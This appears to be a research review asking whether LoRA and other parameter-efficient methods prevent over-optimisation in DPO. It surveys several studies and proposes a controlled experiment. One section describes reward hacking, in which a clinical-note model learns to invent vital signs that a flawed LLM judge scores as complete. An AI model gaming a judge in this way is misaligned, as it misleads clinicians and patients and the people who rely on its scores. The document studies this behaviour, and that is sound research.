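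A run is a useful counterexample only if quality was measured separately from the implicit reward, at more than one point in training. Four papers from 2026 report such measurements. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* reports DPO runs on summaries of Reddit posts. Barla and colleagues trained chat models. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues trained a model to write clinical notes. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang trained a customer-service agent.

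| Task | Model size | LoRA rank | Learning rate | Beta | Length of training | Who or what judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 8B | 16 | 0.0000005 | 0.01 | 4 epochs, about 5,800 updates | GPT-4 |
| Chat | 7B to 34B | 16 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | Several epochs | Llama 3 70B |
| Customer service | 9B | 16 | 0.000002 to 0.000008 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 60 to 200 updates | The benchmark's own checks |
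| Clinical notes | 4B | 8 | 0.00002 | 0.1 | Up to 128 updates | GPT-5.6 Terra |

Tang compared 16 DPO configurations. All 16 appear to have used rank-16 adapters, because the paper describes only one adapter set-up and lists only beta, the learning rate and the number of updates as varying.

### Declines at rank 16

In the Reddit experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 92,900 pairs for four epochs. After one, two and four epochs, the model summarised 512 held-out posts, and GPT-4 compared these summaries with the starting model's. They also trained models with two DPO variants, χPO and their own SquaredPO, using the same adapter settings. The table gives win rates against the starting model, so a score below 50% means training made the summaries worse.

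| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% ± 1.0 | 51.2% ± 0.8 | 50.8% ± 0.7 |
| 2 | 45.0% ± 1.1 | 48.9% ± 1.1 | 50.6% ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 34.7% ± 1.3 | 48.3% ± 1.1 | 51.0% ± 0.7 |

After four epochs of DPO with a low-rank adapter, GPT-4 preferred the original model to the trained one about two times in three. The adapter went well past its best point even though the learning rate, 0.0000005, was low for LoRA, which makes the result harder to dismiss. However, beta was very low, so the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak.

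DPO had barely improved the summaries even at its best. The first checkpoint came after a full epoch, so quality may have peaked higher before then. Or the model, which could already summarise well, may have had little to learn from the preference pairs. GPT-4 and the labellers may also have favoured different kinds of summary. If so, the model would score worse with GPT-4 as it fitted the labels more closely, without exploiting anything.

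The researchers also tracked the log ratio of every preferred summary in the training set. With DPO, both the mean and the median fell throughout the four epochs. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.99% became less likely again in the second, and 99.63% fell in all four. The learning rate decreased linearly during training, which would normally help a run level off. Displacement is not the same as KL, and the later falls may have been smaller than the earlier ones, but these results show no sign of an adapter reaching a limit.

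Displacement was less persistent when they trained Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, also with LoRA. Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first epoch, 93.7% became less likely again in the second, but only 35.6% did so in all four. They used this run to study displacement and did not report win rates for it.

Barla and colleagues found a clearer rise and fall in chat models. They trained on UltraFeedback with adapters on all the linear layers. After each epoch, the model answered the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared its answers with the starting model's. The win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. They report this pattern for every model they trained, up to 34 billion parameters. They used only one random seed, but the same pattern is unlikely to appear in several models by chance.

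The judge was also a different model from GPT-4, which had scored the answers in the training data. Both models may be biased towards long answers. DPO often makes answers longer, and if it did so here, this bias would have tended to hide a decline, so it is unlikely to explain one.

In Barla and colleagues' training curves, higher loss on held-out pairs went with better win rates, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss did not give the best answers. They conclude that early stopping is not an option, because developers cannot monitor the quality of answers during training. That seems too strong. One epoch of training took 3.6 hours for their 8B model, and generating and judging a full set of AlpacaEval answers took about half an hour, even with their own slower method of generating text. A developer could run that evaluation after every epoch.

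Tang's study uses much less data but directly compares two lengths of training. Its agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, used software tools to serve simulated airline, retail, telecom and banking customers. Tang compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, found where they diverged, and used the two actions at that point as a preference pair. This gave 161 pairs. The first two configurations below differ only in the number of updates.

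| Updates | Beta | Learning rate | Lead of preferred action | Implicit reward of preferred action | Pairs ranked correctly | Effect on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.000005 | 2.83 | +0.03 | 93% | Better on airline, retail and banking |
| 150 | 0.20 | 0.000005 | 3.93 | −0.28 | 91% | Banking fell to 0.01 |
| 150 | 0.15 | 0.000008 | 5.05 | −1.16 | 94% | Severe losses on airline and retail |

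With 50 more updates, the average lead of the preferred action grew by 39%, while the average reward on banking tasks collapsed. This is over-optimisation by the usual definition, but the absolute drop was small because the banking score was only 0.072 after 100 updates and 0.058 before DPO. If each task counts as either solved or unsolved, the agent went from solving about seven of 97 tasks to solving one. Tang gives no error bars. The third configuration is more worrying because the agent had been much better at airline and retail tasks, so its performance could fall further.

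The quality measure is unusually objective. On airline and retail tasks, for example, the benchmark checks whether the customer database ends up in the right state. The measure is partly tied to the training data, because Tang built the preference pairs from attempts at the same tasks and used the benchmark's annotations to remove misleading pairs. But that should have made it easier for DPO to raise the score, so it does not explain the decline.

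One of Tang's earlier adapters also did worse than the agent without it, averaging a reward of 0.296 compared with 0.349. That is not good evidence of over-optimisation, because Tang had trained the adapter without the planning instructions that the agent received in use.

Tang suggests choosing checkpoints at which the implicit reward of preferred actions is still positive. Across the 16 configurations, this worked better than choosing by the lead or the ranking accuracy. It may not work for ordinary chat or summarisation data, since Rafailov and colleagues found that quality could improve while preferred answers became somewhat less likely.

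### A shortcut at rank 8

The clinical-notes experiment has the smallest adapter of the four and shows most clearly what the model exploited. Qwen3-4B wrote notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and Qwen3-8B judged how completely each note covered nine elements, including symptoms, examination findings and vital signs. The judge rewarded vital signs even when the model had made them up. In one transcript, the doctor says only that the patient's vital signs look completely normal. A model trained against this judge wrote down a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures, and the judge gave the note full marks.

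Dandapanthula and colleagues tried to repair the judge before using it for their main experiment. They gave another AI model eight notes scored by both the judge and GPT-5.6 Terra, and asked it to rewrite the grading instructions. In one version, the eight notes came from the untrained model, which rarely invents vital signs. The examples therefore did little to expose the flaw, and the revised judge still overrated notes with invented vital signs. They then used the revised judge to rank notes from a fixed pool of 256, formed 32 preference pairs and trained a rank-8 adapter with DPO.

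| Updates | Original judge's score | Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.830 | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| 32 | 0.839 | 0.663 | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.860 | 0.589 | 15.1% |
| 128 | 0.875 | 0.563 | 19.8% |

The judge's score rose throughout, while quality rose slightly and then fell. The revised judge, which had ranked the training pairs, also scored the notes higher after 128 updates than before training. The results are averages over three runs, and the final quality was below the untrained model's in all three.

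GPT-5.6 Terra's scores were never used in the preference pairs, though its comments on the eight notes influenced the revised instructions. Its overall quality scores are open to question because it is a language model, not a physician. Counting the numbers in a note that do not appear in the transcript is a much simpler task, and the rise in invented vital signs is too large for small counting errors to explain.

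The adapter covered only the attention matrices and left the feed-forward layers frozen, which Sun and colleagues thought might regularise training. The model still learned the shortcut within 64 updates. A model trained on many clinical notes can already generate normal blood pressure readings, so the adapter only had to make them more likely.

### Adapters that did not decline

The same experiment also produced adapters that did not lower the quality of the notes. In the other version, Dandapanthula and colleagues drew the eight notes from a model already trained against the original judge, with extra weight on notes that this model was less likely to write. These examples exposed the flaw, and under the new instructions a note got no credit for vital signs if the numbers were invented. After 128 updates, the notes scored 0.658 for quality, slightly above the untrained model's 0.651, and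 only 1.0% had three or more invented vital signs.

Both versions used plain DPO with the same pool of notes, adapter settings and number of updates, and differed only in how the notes were ranked. At 128 updates, the gap in quality was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). An adapter of this size could therefore preserve quality when the labels were good, but it did not make up for bad labels.

In the Reddit experiment, changing the loss had a similar effect. SquaredPO divides beta by the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability under the reference model:

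$$\beta_{\text{effective}} = \beta \times \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}$$

With SquaredPO, if a preferred answer becomes 100 times less likely, its effective beta rises from 0.01 to 1, which strongly discourages further drops in its likelihood. Only 4.2% of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first epoch kept becoming less likely through the fourth, and the win rate stayed around 51%. SquaredPO therefore avoided harm but hardly improved on the starting model. Both losses used rank 16, so the 16-point gap in win rate after four epochs must come from the loss.

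Barla and colleagues avoided the decline by using several adapters instead of one. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate parts, trains one adapter on each part with a slightly modified DPO loss, and favours answers that all the adapters find likely. With three adapters for Llama and two for the 7B models, win rates rose and then stabilised. They attribute this to the caution that comes from requiring the adapters to agree. Fewer updates may also contribute, because each of three adapters sees a third of the data and so takes a third as many updates per epoch. PEPO would then look more stable when win rate is plotted against epochs than it would at an equal number of updates.

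Tang's 100-update run also improved the agent, raising its average reward across all the tasks from 0.338 to 0.355, with most of the gain on airline and retail tasks. The gain is probably overstated, because Tang picked this checkpoint partly for having the highest reward of the 16 and tested it on the same tasks. But it is still an example of plain DPO with a rank-16 adapter that stopped before the damage began.

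In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) report rank-32 results that look even better. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one goal and then on another, for one epoch each, and checked whether the second stage reduced accuracy on the first goal. On UltraFeedback, the model ranked 85.1% of held-out instruction-following pairs correctly after training on instruction-following, and 87.8% after further training on honesty. But on HH-RLHF, accuracy on helpfulness fell from 66.1% to 55.4% after further training on harmlessness.

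These measurements cannot rule out over-optimisation, because they don't measure the quality of new answers. They are computed from the log-probabilities of fixed answers, so they only show how well the implicit reward agrees with the labels.

The same results do show how large the lead in implicit reward can become with an adapter. With PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the preferred answer's average lead on held-out harmlessness pairs was 14.1 after the first stage and 16.9 after the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 16.9 means that a labeller would pick the preferred answer with odds of more than 20 million to one, and no human labels are that reliable. Beta was 0.3 in these runs, so an average lead of 16.9 means that the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities had widened by about 56 on average.

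This was hard to detect from the weights. During the second stage on UltraFeedback, the adapter's parameters changed by only about 16% of their overall size, but the average lead on instruction-following pairs rose from 8.2 to 15.1.

### Inference without a control

Quality declined at ranks 8 and 16, so a low-rank adapter cannot be relied on to stop DPO before quality falls. The adapter may still limit how far the model drifts, but only after the answers have already become worse. An adapter of rank 1 or 2 might behave differently.

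None of these experiments included full fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether adapters delayed the decline, made it milder or made it worse. For example, the Reddit model's win rate was 34.7% after four epochs. If full fine-tuning had reached 34.7% after two epochs, the adapter might only have slowed the decline. If it had reached 20% after four, the adapter might have followed a better path or just drifted less. If it had stayed at 45%, the adapter would have done harm. The researchers used LoRA to save computing power and say they expect the same trends with full fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

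Results from another paper are a poor substitute for the missing control. Even the two rank-16 studies on larger datasets differ in when over-optimisation appeared. In the Reddit experiment, DPO was already worse than the starting model after two epochs, while the chat models were still improving for the first few epochs despite a learning rate 20 times higher. Beta, the data, the starting models and the judges also differed. A difference between an adapter in one paper and full fine-tuning in another is therefore very weak evidence about adapters.

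The results also do not show whether these declines would occur in a single pass through the data. In the Reddit and chat experiments, the measured declines came after the first epoch. In the clinical-notes experiment, the model had trained on each pair about four times on average by the 64th update. Tang used at least eight pairs per update, so 150 updates made at least seven passes through the data. Memorising repeated pairs could have contributed to each decline.

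A decline over repeated epochs is evidence against the view that LoRA prevents overfitting. But many developers run DPO for only one epoch, and these experiments do not show that an adapter would over-optimise in that time. The Reddit run was still slightly ahead of its starting model at the end of the first epoch.

It is also hard to say how common such declines are. Researchers who propose a cure for over-optimisation have good reason to choose settings in which plain DPO fails, since it would otherwise make a less interesting baseline. The Reddit and chat studies both propose such a cure, and the clinical-notes study used a judge with a known weakness. These studies show that adapters can over-optimise under DPO, but counting published failures would overstate how often this happens in ordinary use.

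## Adapters, rotations and full fine-tuning compared under DPO

Few researchers have run DPO with both an adapter and full fine-tuning, and most choose one and expect the other to behave similarly. Zephyr's developers trained all the weights. They wrote that they had not tried LoRA but expected similar results, as quoted by timlim123 in the Hugging Face question *Did the LoRa finetuned model end up performing the same*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* reports only LoRA runs, with the same trends expected under full fine-tuning. In 2024, Marie still considered LoRA's effect on DPO understudied in *DPO Full Training vs. LoRA*.

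Existing comparisons control for different things. Some use the same learning rate for both methods, so they mostly compare speed. Others set a separate rate for each method but test only the final model.

### The same learning rate

Hugging Face users have published two DPO runs that differ mainly in method. One, *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, trained all the weights, and the other used LoRA. Both started from Zephyr's supervised model, trained on UltraFeedback pairs and used a learning rate of 0.0000005. The published rewards and log-probabilities imply a beta of 0.01 in both. The last column of the table repeats the QLoRA run, which had the same starting model and data but ten times the learning rate.

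| Measured on held-out pairs | Full fine-tuning, rate 0.0000005 | LoRA, rate 0.0000005 | QLoRA, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.503 | 0.589 | 0.530 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 76.2% | 70.4% | 72.8% |
| Lead of the preferred answer in implicit reward | 0.94 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Change in log-probability of preferred answers | −105 | −27 | −307 |

At the same learning rate, the preferred answers lost about a quarter as much log-probability with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. This difference isn't enough to show that the adapter protected the model, because the adapter had also learned less. At ten times the rate, an adapter produced three times as much displacement as full fine-tuning.

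The faster adapter also ranked fewer pairs correctly than full fine-tuning, despite its much larger average lead. This could be because a restricted update has to disturb more answers to separate the same pairs, but it could also be because the learning rate was too high or because storing the frozen weights at reduced precision did some harm. The runs may also have differed in batch size and length, and none of these figures measures the quality of new answers.

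### The same drift

*BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to stop DPO from amplifying gender and racial biases, contains a more careful but preliminary comparison. The researchers planned to use LoRA for their 8-billion-parameter models, so they first checked on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that an adapter amplified the biases as much as full fine-tuning did. Every run used the same pairs and random seed and lasted 1,000 training steps. The adapters had rank 32 and covered all the linear layers. The researchers tracked the probabilities for "woman" and "black", which were both close to 50% in the reference model.

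| DPO run | Learning rate | Probability of "woman" | Probability of "black" | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 49.8% | 51.7% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 96.4% | 99.2% | 0.037 |
| LoRA | 0.000005 | 95.2% | 98.8% | 0.038 |
| LoRA | 0.00002 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.032 |

With ten times the learning rate, LoRA reached almost the same KL as full fine-tuning in the same number of steps, and it amplified both biases almost as much. This is good evidence that adapters only delay the problem. The researchers chose this learning rate because it made LoRA match full fine-tuning, so agreement on any one measure would mean little. But they tried only two rates, and a single rate is unlikely to make several measures agree unless the two methods behave similarly. Their bias-corrected version of DPO also removed similar amounts of gender bias with each method, 93% with LoRA and 90%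 with full fine-tuning.

The last row shows that, at the highest learning rate, the adapter drifted less in KL than full fine-tuning but amplified the biases more. Two runs with the same KL may therefore not have exploited the data equally, so exploitation has to be measured separately.

The check used one seed and a very small model, and it probably stopped before over-optimisation set in. The KL values appear to be per-token averages. If so, they are below the range of 0.05 to 0.12 in which Sun and colleagues' PPO models did best, so the two methods could start to differ later in training.

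### A small model with two possible answers

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found that full fine-tuning beat LoRA. They trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. These are the accuracies of the best checkpoints:

| | After supervised training | After DPO | Gain from DPO |
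|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.87% | 90.05% | 0.18 points |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 87.70% | 88.48% | 0.78 points |

Full fine-tuning finished ahead, but its entire lead came from the supervised stage. Each DPO run started from the best supervised model trained by the same method, and the gap narrowed from 2.17 points to 1.57 during DPO. Feng and Yang had tuned DPO's learning rate with full fine-tuning only, and using the chosen rate of 0.000005 in their later DPO experiments probably held LoRA back.

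They also compared ranks after three epochs each, but with supervised training. Full fine-tuning scored 89.24%, and LoRA scored 85.67% at rank 4, 86.34% at rank 8 and 85.15% at rank 16. Alpha stayed at 16, so the multiplier on the correction was four times as large at rank 4 as at rank 16.

The task is also a poor model of ordinary DPO. The classifier has only two possible outputs, so any probability that one loses must go to the other. Feng and Yang's version of the loss leaves out the reference model. If $z$ is the log of the correct label's probability divided by the wrong label's, the two losses are

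$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}} = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta z)$$

The two differ only in the factor $\beta$, which was set to 0.2, so the DPO stage was close to more supervised training. Probability could not shift to an unlabelled answer, and the model could not gain by writing longer answers. The experiment provides some evidence about how well LoRA fits a small model to a classification task, but almost none about over-optimisation.

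### Rank under DPO

Other studies have varied the size of the adapter without including full fine-tuning. *LoRTA* (Hounie, Kanatsoulis and colleagues, 2024) introduced a smaller adapter than LoRA. It treats the corrections to all the weight matrices as one block of numbers and builds that block from a few shared vectors, whereas LoRA corrects each matrix separately. At rank 1, LoRA needed about 524,000 trainable numbers for Llama2-7B, and LoRTA about 4,000.

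Hounie and colleagues trained LoRTA and LoRA adapters for one epoch on a public set of preference pairs, with the same learning rate and a beta of 0.1. LoRTA reached a held-out loss of 0.43 and an MT-Bench score of 4.14, compared with 0.44 and 4.08 for LoRA. Cutting the number of parameters by 99% therefore barely affected how well the model fitted the preferences. Having few parameters probably doesn't prevent an adapter from lowering the DPO loss.

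The DPO loss went up and down as LoRTA's rank increased, and at rank 2 it was higher than LoRA's. Yet LoRTA beat rank-1 LoRA on MT-Bench at every rank tested, including rank 2, so DPO loss was again a poor guide to answer quality. These results do not show how LoRA's own rank affects DPO, because a unit of rank in LoRTA is different from one in LoRA and much smaller. Hounie and colleagues did not tune the settings for each rank, and suggest that doing so might smooth out the pattern.

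The largest test of LoRA itself is in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026). The researchers trained agents with DPO to be safe, helpful or both. They used four models of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, two values of beta, two AI evaluators and three random seeds, and ran every combination at ranks 16 and 64, for a total of 480. Results at the two ranks were roughly the same. The researchers wanted to add full fine-tuning but did not have enough memory. The study weakens any claim that protection depends on the exact rank, although both ranks may be high enough to behave like full fine-tuning.

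### Rotating weights instead of adding to them

*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoPO, which also trains very few parameters but was designed to prevent exploitation. RoPO keeps the DPO loss and changes only which weight updates are possible, so it is an implicit regulariser in the same sense as LoRA might be. The figures below are from the August 2025 version of the paper.

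The method treats each column of a weight matrix as a neuron, $w_i$. A neuron has a length and a direction. RoPO rotates all the neurons in a matrix together, then stretches or shrinks each one separately:

$$w_i' = m_i\, R\, \frac{w_i}{\lVert w_i\rVert}$$

Here $R$ is a trainable rotation matrix and $m_i$ is a trainable length, which starts at the neuron's original length. A rotation satisfies $R^\top R = I$, so

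$$(Rw_i)\cdot(Rw_j) = w_i^\top R^\top R\, w_j = w_i\cdot w_j$$

and the angle between any two neurons stays the same. In two dimensions, if neurons point at 0° and 60° and training rotates them by 20°, they end up at 20° and 80°, still 60° apart. Making one of them longer does not change that. The layer's output does change, because the input stays where it was while the neurons turn.

A general rotation in 4,096 dimensions would need about 8.4 million parameters, so Yang and colleagues build $R$ from simpler pieces. One piece is a pair of reflections, which together produce a rotation in a single plane. The rest are small rotations that each mix two neighbouring coordinates. At the start of training, the reflections cancel out and the small rotations all have angle zero, so the model is identical to the reference model.

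For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes 16,383 trainable parameters, one fewer than a rank-2 LoRA adapter. Yang and colleagues rotate only the query and value matrices in the attention layers, so the total is about 0.015% of the model's parameters.

RoPO has few parameters, but its updates are not low-rank. Its small rotations can together turn nearly every direction in the space, so the change to a weight matrix can have almost full rank. Comparing RoPO with LoRA could therefore help separate the effect of having few parameters from the effect of low rank, since LoRA imposes both restrictions. RoPO also limits how far rotation can move the weights, because rotating a neuron's weight vector changes it by at most twice its length. But that limit is far too loose to prevent over-optimisation, and RoPO does not limit how much the weights can stretch.

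### Is neuron collapse to blame?

Yang and colleagues designed RoPO around a theory of why DPO goes wrong. They argue that part of a model's knowledge lies in the angles between its neurons, and that DPO makes neurons bunch together in similar directions. The neurons then become partly redundant, and the model starts to ramble, repeat itself and forget. To measure bunching, they use hyperspherical energy:

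$$\mathrm{HE}(W) = \sum_{i\neq j} \lVert \hat w_i - \hat w_j\rVert^{-1}$$

where $\hat w_i$ is neuron $i$ scaled to length 1. Two neurons at right angles contribute 0.71 to the sum each time the pair is counted, and two neurons 10° apart contribute 5.7.

In the query and value matrices of the first two layers, supervised fine-tuning lowered this energy and DPO raised it, with a larger rise at lower beta. This fits the theory but does not establish it, because lower beta lets a model change more in many ways, and energy could rise alongside over-optimisation without causing it.

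Their ablations, in which they removed parts of the method, provide a better test. Removing either the reflections or the small rotations still leaves a pure rotation, so every angle stays the same. They also tried DoRA, a variant of LoRA that separates length from direction as RoPO does but changes the directions with a low-rank update, which can alter the angles. These are the scores for Mistral 7B, where higher is better:

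| Method | Preserves angles | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reflections | Yes | 9.5 | 13.2 | 19.6 |
| Without small rotations | Yes | 10.2 | 13.5 | 21.8 |
| DoRA, rank 4 | No | 10.0 | 14.9 | 17.0 |

Both partial versions of RoPO preserve angles, and they clearly beat DoRA on MT-Bench but not on the other two benchmarks. But with Llama 3, the version without reflections lost to DoRA on all three. So preserving angles may matter, but it doesn't seem to be enough, and the range of rotations available to training seems to matter too.

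### What RoPO changed, and what LoRA did in the same test

Yang and colleagues trained each model for one epoch on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o compare the model's answers with GPT-4's. The learning rate was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning, 0.00002 for LoRA and DoRA, and 0.001 for RoPO. The table again shows results for Mistral 7B.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Average length | MT-Bench, length-weighted | Average length |
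|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting point | 2.5 | 790 | 12.8 | 808 |
| DPO, full fine-tuning | 9.7 | 1,347 | 14.8 | 1,591 |
| DPO, full fine-tuning, beta 0.3 | 8.1 | 1,194 | 13.8 | 1,390 |
| DPO, LoRA | 6.2 | 962 | 16.0 | 920 |
| RoPO | 11.4 | 1,042 | 24.0 | 970 |

RoPO also beat the best of the other methods tested, including several designed to reduce DPO's bias towards length. Its lead in win rate was at most 0.5 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and between 1.9 and 4.0 percentage points on MT-Bench. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points if each question counts once. Five human annotators also compared answers from the Llama 3 models, and Yang and colleagues report a statistically significant result in RoPO's favour.

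Much of RoPO's advantage over ordinary DPO comes from shorter answers. The length-weighted score is the win rate multiplied by the length of GPT-4's answers and divided by the length of the model's own. Removing this weighting using the average lengths suggests that RoPO and full fine-tuning had nearly the same plain win rate on MT-Bench. RoPO's answers were 39% shorter, which is an improvement if the extra text was padding. With Llama 2 13B, the two methods produced answers of similar length, but RoPO still scored 22.4 to DPO's 15.0, so length does not explain all of RoPO's advantage.

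LoRA's answers were short too, but its plain win rates were about 30% lower than full fine-tuning's on AlpacaEval 2 and 37% lower on MT-Bench. The LoRA model had moved less from the starting model in both answer length and quality. The low-rank restriction may have hurt performance, or LoRA may have been at an earlier stage of the same progression as full fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues also measured diversity as the share of distinct word sequences in a model's output. They report that RoPO preserved diversity, while nearly all the other methods reduced it significantly. However, longer texts usually repeat more word sequences, so RoPO's shorter answers would have helped its score.

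To test retained knowledge, they first trained Llama 3 8B on eight sets of common-sense questions, then trained it for chat.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Average on the eight earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| After common-sense training | 3.4 | 85.0% |
| DPO, full fine-tuning | 11.6 | 83.8% |
| DPO, LoRA | 9.4 | 85.0% |
| IPO, full fine-tuning | 7.6 | 85.1% |
| RoPO | 13.7 | 85.4% |

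This is the closest DPO counterpart to the finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less. LoRA fully preserved the earlier skills but improved chat by about three quarters as much as full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning with IPO's squared loss also learned less and forgot nothing, so this trade-off can occur without an adapter. RoPO did better on both measures, but there was little forgetting to prevent because ordinary DPO lost only 1.2 points.

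The LoRA and DoRA runs roughly separate the effect of RoPO's rotations from that of training few parameters. All three methods train a small fraction of the model, and RoPO had the best win rates, so few parameters alone cannot explain its results. But their parameter counts were not matched, and their learning rates differed by a factor of 50. We also cannot tell from this comparison whether the benefit comes from preserving angles or from allowing high-rank updates, because RoPO does both and LoRA does neither.

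RoPO may give better quality than full fine-tuning for the same amount of drift. Yang and colleagues found that the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers fell about as little with RoPO as with full fine-tuning at a beta of 0.3. On Mistral, RoPO scored 11.4 on AlpacaEval 2, while full fine-tuning at that beta scored 8.1. However, the probabilities come from Llama 3 and describe fixed answers, so these results do not measure quality at equal drift.

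### The missing experiment

No published experiment plots quality against drift for both LoRA and full fine-tuning under DPO and continues past the peak in quality. Such an experiment could start small, with a 1-billion-parameter model, because Rafailov and colleagues' model of that size over-optimised more than their larger ones.

The experiment could compare full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 1, 16 and 256, all starting from the same reference model and using the same pairs and beta. A low beta and a large dataset would bring the peak within the first pass through the data, which would rule out memorisation of repeated pairs. The adapters should cover all linear layers. If rank matters, the researchers can then test placement separately, as *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) does for DPO. One of its set-ups puts rank-16 adapters on nine layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and another spreads the same total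 rank over all 28 layers.

Each method needs its own learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how much this can matter when models are trained with supervision to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. With untuned rates, its comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning was inconclusive. After tuning, with 15 seeds per method, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, close enough to count as equivalent. Tuning also cut the standard deviation across LoRA's seeds from 1.99 points to 0.65. For DPO, researchers should choose the rate whose best checkpoint gives the best answers on a separate set of prompts, because DPO loss is a poor guide to answer quality.

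They should then hold the learning rate constant and continue each run until quality has clearly fallen. If an adapter's quality doesn't fall, they should train it for perhaps ten times as long as full fine-tuning took to reach peak quality, and then do the same at a higher learning rate.

At each checkpoint, the researchers would sample new answers and measure KL, length and quality. A strong reward model could label the pairs and define true quality, as Nguyen and colleagues did. A second judge that had no part in the labelling, with people checking a sample, would help catch flaws in the reward model. The data could also include a planted shortcut, such as a phrase that appears more often in preferred answers but does not improve them. Counting that phrase would measure exploitation without a judge.

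Two cheap controls would show whether the low rank itself is responsible for any benefit. One is full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate. The other comes from *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), which compared many ways of limiting forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter model. Simply averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off between new and old abilities. For any update $\Delta W$, averaging gives

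$$W_\lambda = W + \lambda\,\Delta W, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The researchers could shrink a fully fine-tuned model's update, as lowering alpha after training does with LoRA, until the model's KL matches the adapter's. If its answers were then as good as the adapter's, a developer could get the same benefit without an adapter.

The three views predict different results:

| Measurement | Adapters protect | Adapters only delay | Restriction does harm |
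|---|---|---|---|
| Quality at equal drift | Higher with adapters, or the same if they protect only by limiting drift | The same at every rank | Lower with adapters, especially at rank 1 |
| Best quality at any checkpoint | Higher, or about the same if drift stops near the peak | The same | Lower |
| Drift in very long runs | Stops before quality falls, if there is a ceiling | Catches up with full fine-tuning | May or may not catch up |
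| Use of the planted shortcut at equal drift | Less, if adapters offer a better path | The same | More, if low rank favours simple features |
| Effect of raising the rank | Protection weakens | Drift may speed up, but the curve stays the same | Answers improve |

The delay view predicts no difference at equal drift. This is harder to establish than a difference, because a noisy experiment would also show no significant gap. The researchers should therefore decide in advance how small a gap would count as no gap, such as 2 percentage points of win rate, and test whether the confidence interval for the difference fits within that margin. With five seeds per method and 2,000 prompts per seed, a 90% interval would extend about 1.4 points either side if results varied between seeds as little as LoRA's did after tuning in the classification test. If they varied as much as LoRA's did before tuning,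 the interval would extend about 2.4 points either side, too wide to confirm the delay view even if it were true.

The answer could also differ by dataset and by rank. For example, rank 1 might do harm while rank 16 follows the same curve as full fine-tuning. Since an adapter could block either a shortcut or a real improvement, the researchers should run the experiment with both an easy and a hard shortcut. Testing four methods at five learning rates each, then running five seeds per method at the chosen rate, would take about 40 runs per dataset, which is small compared with the 480 combinations in the study of safe and helpful agents.
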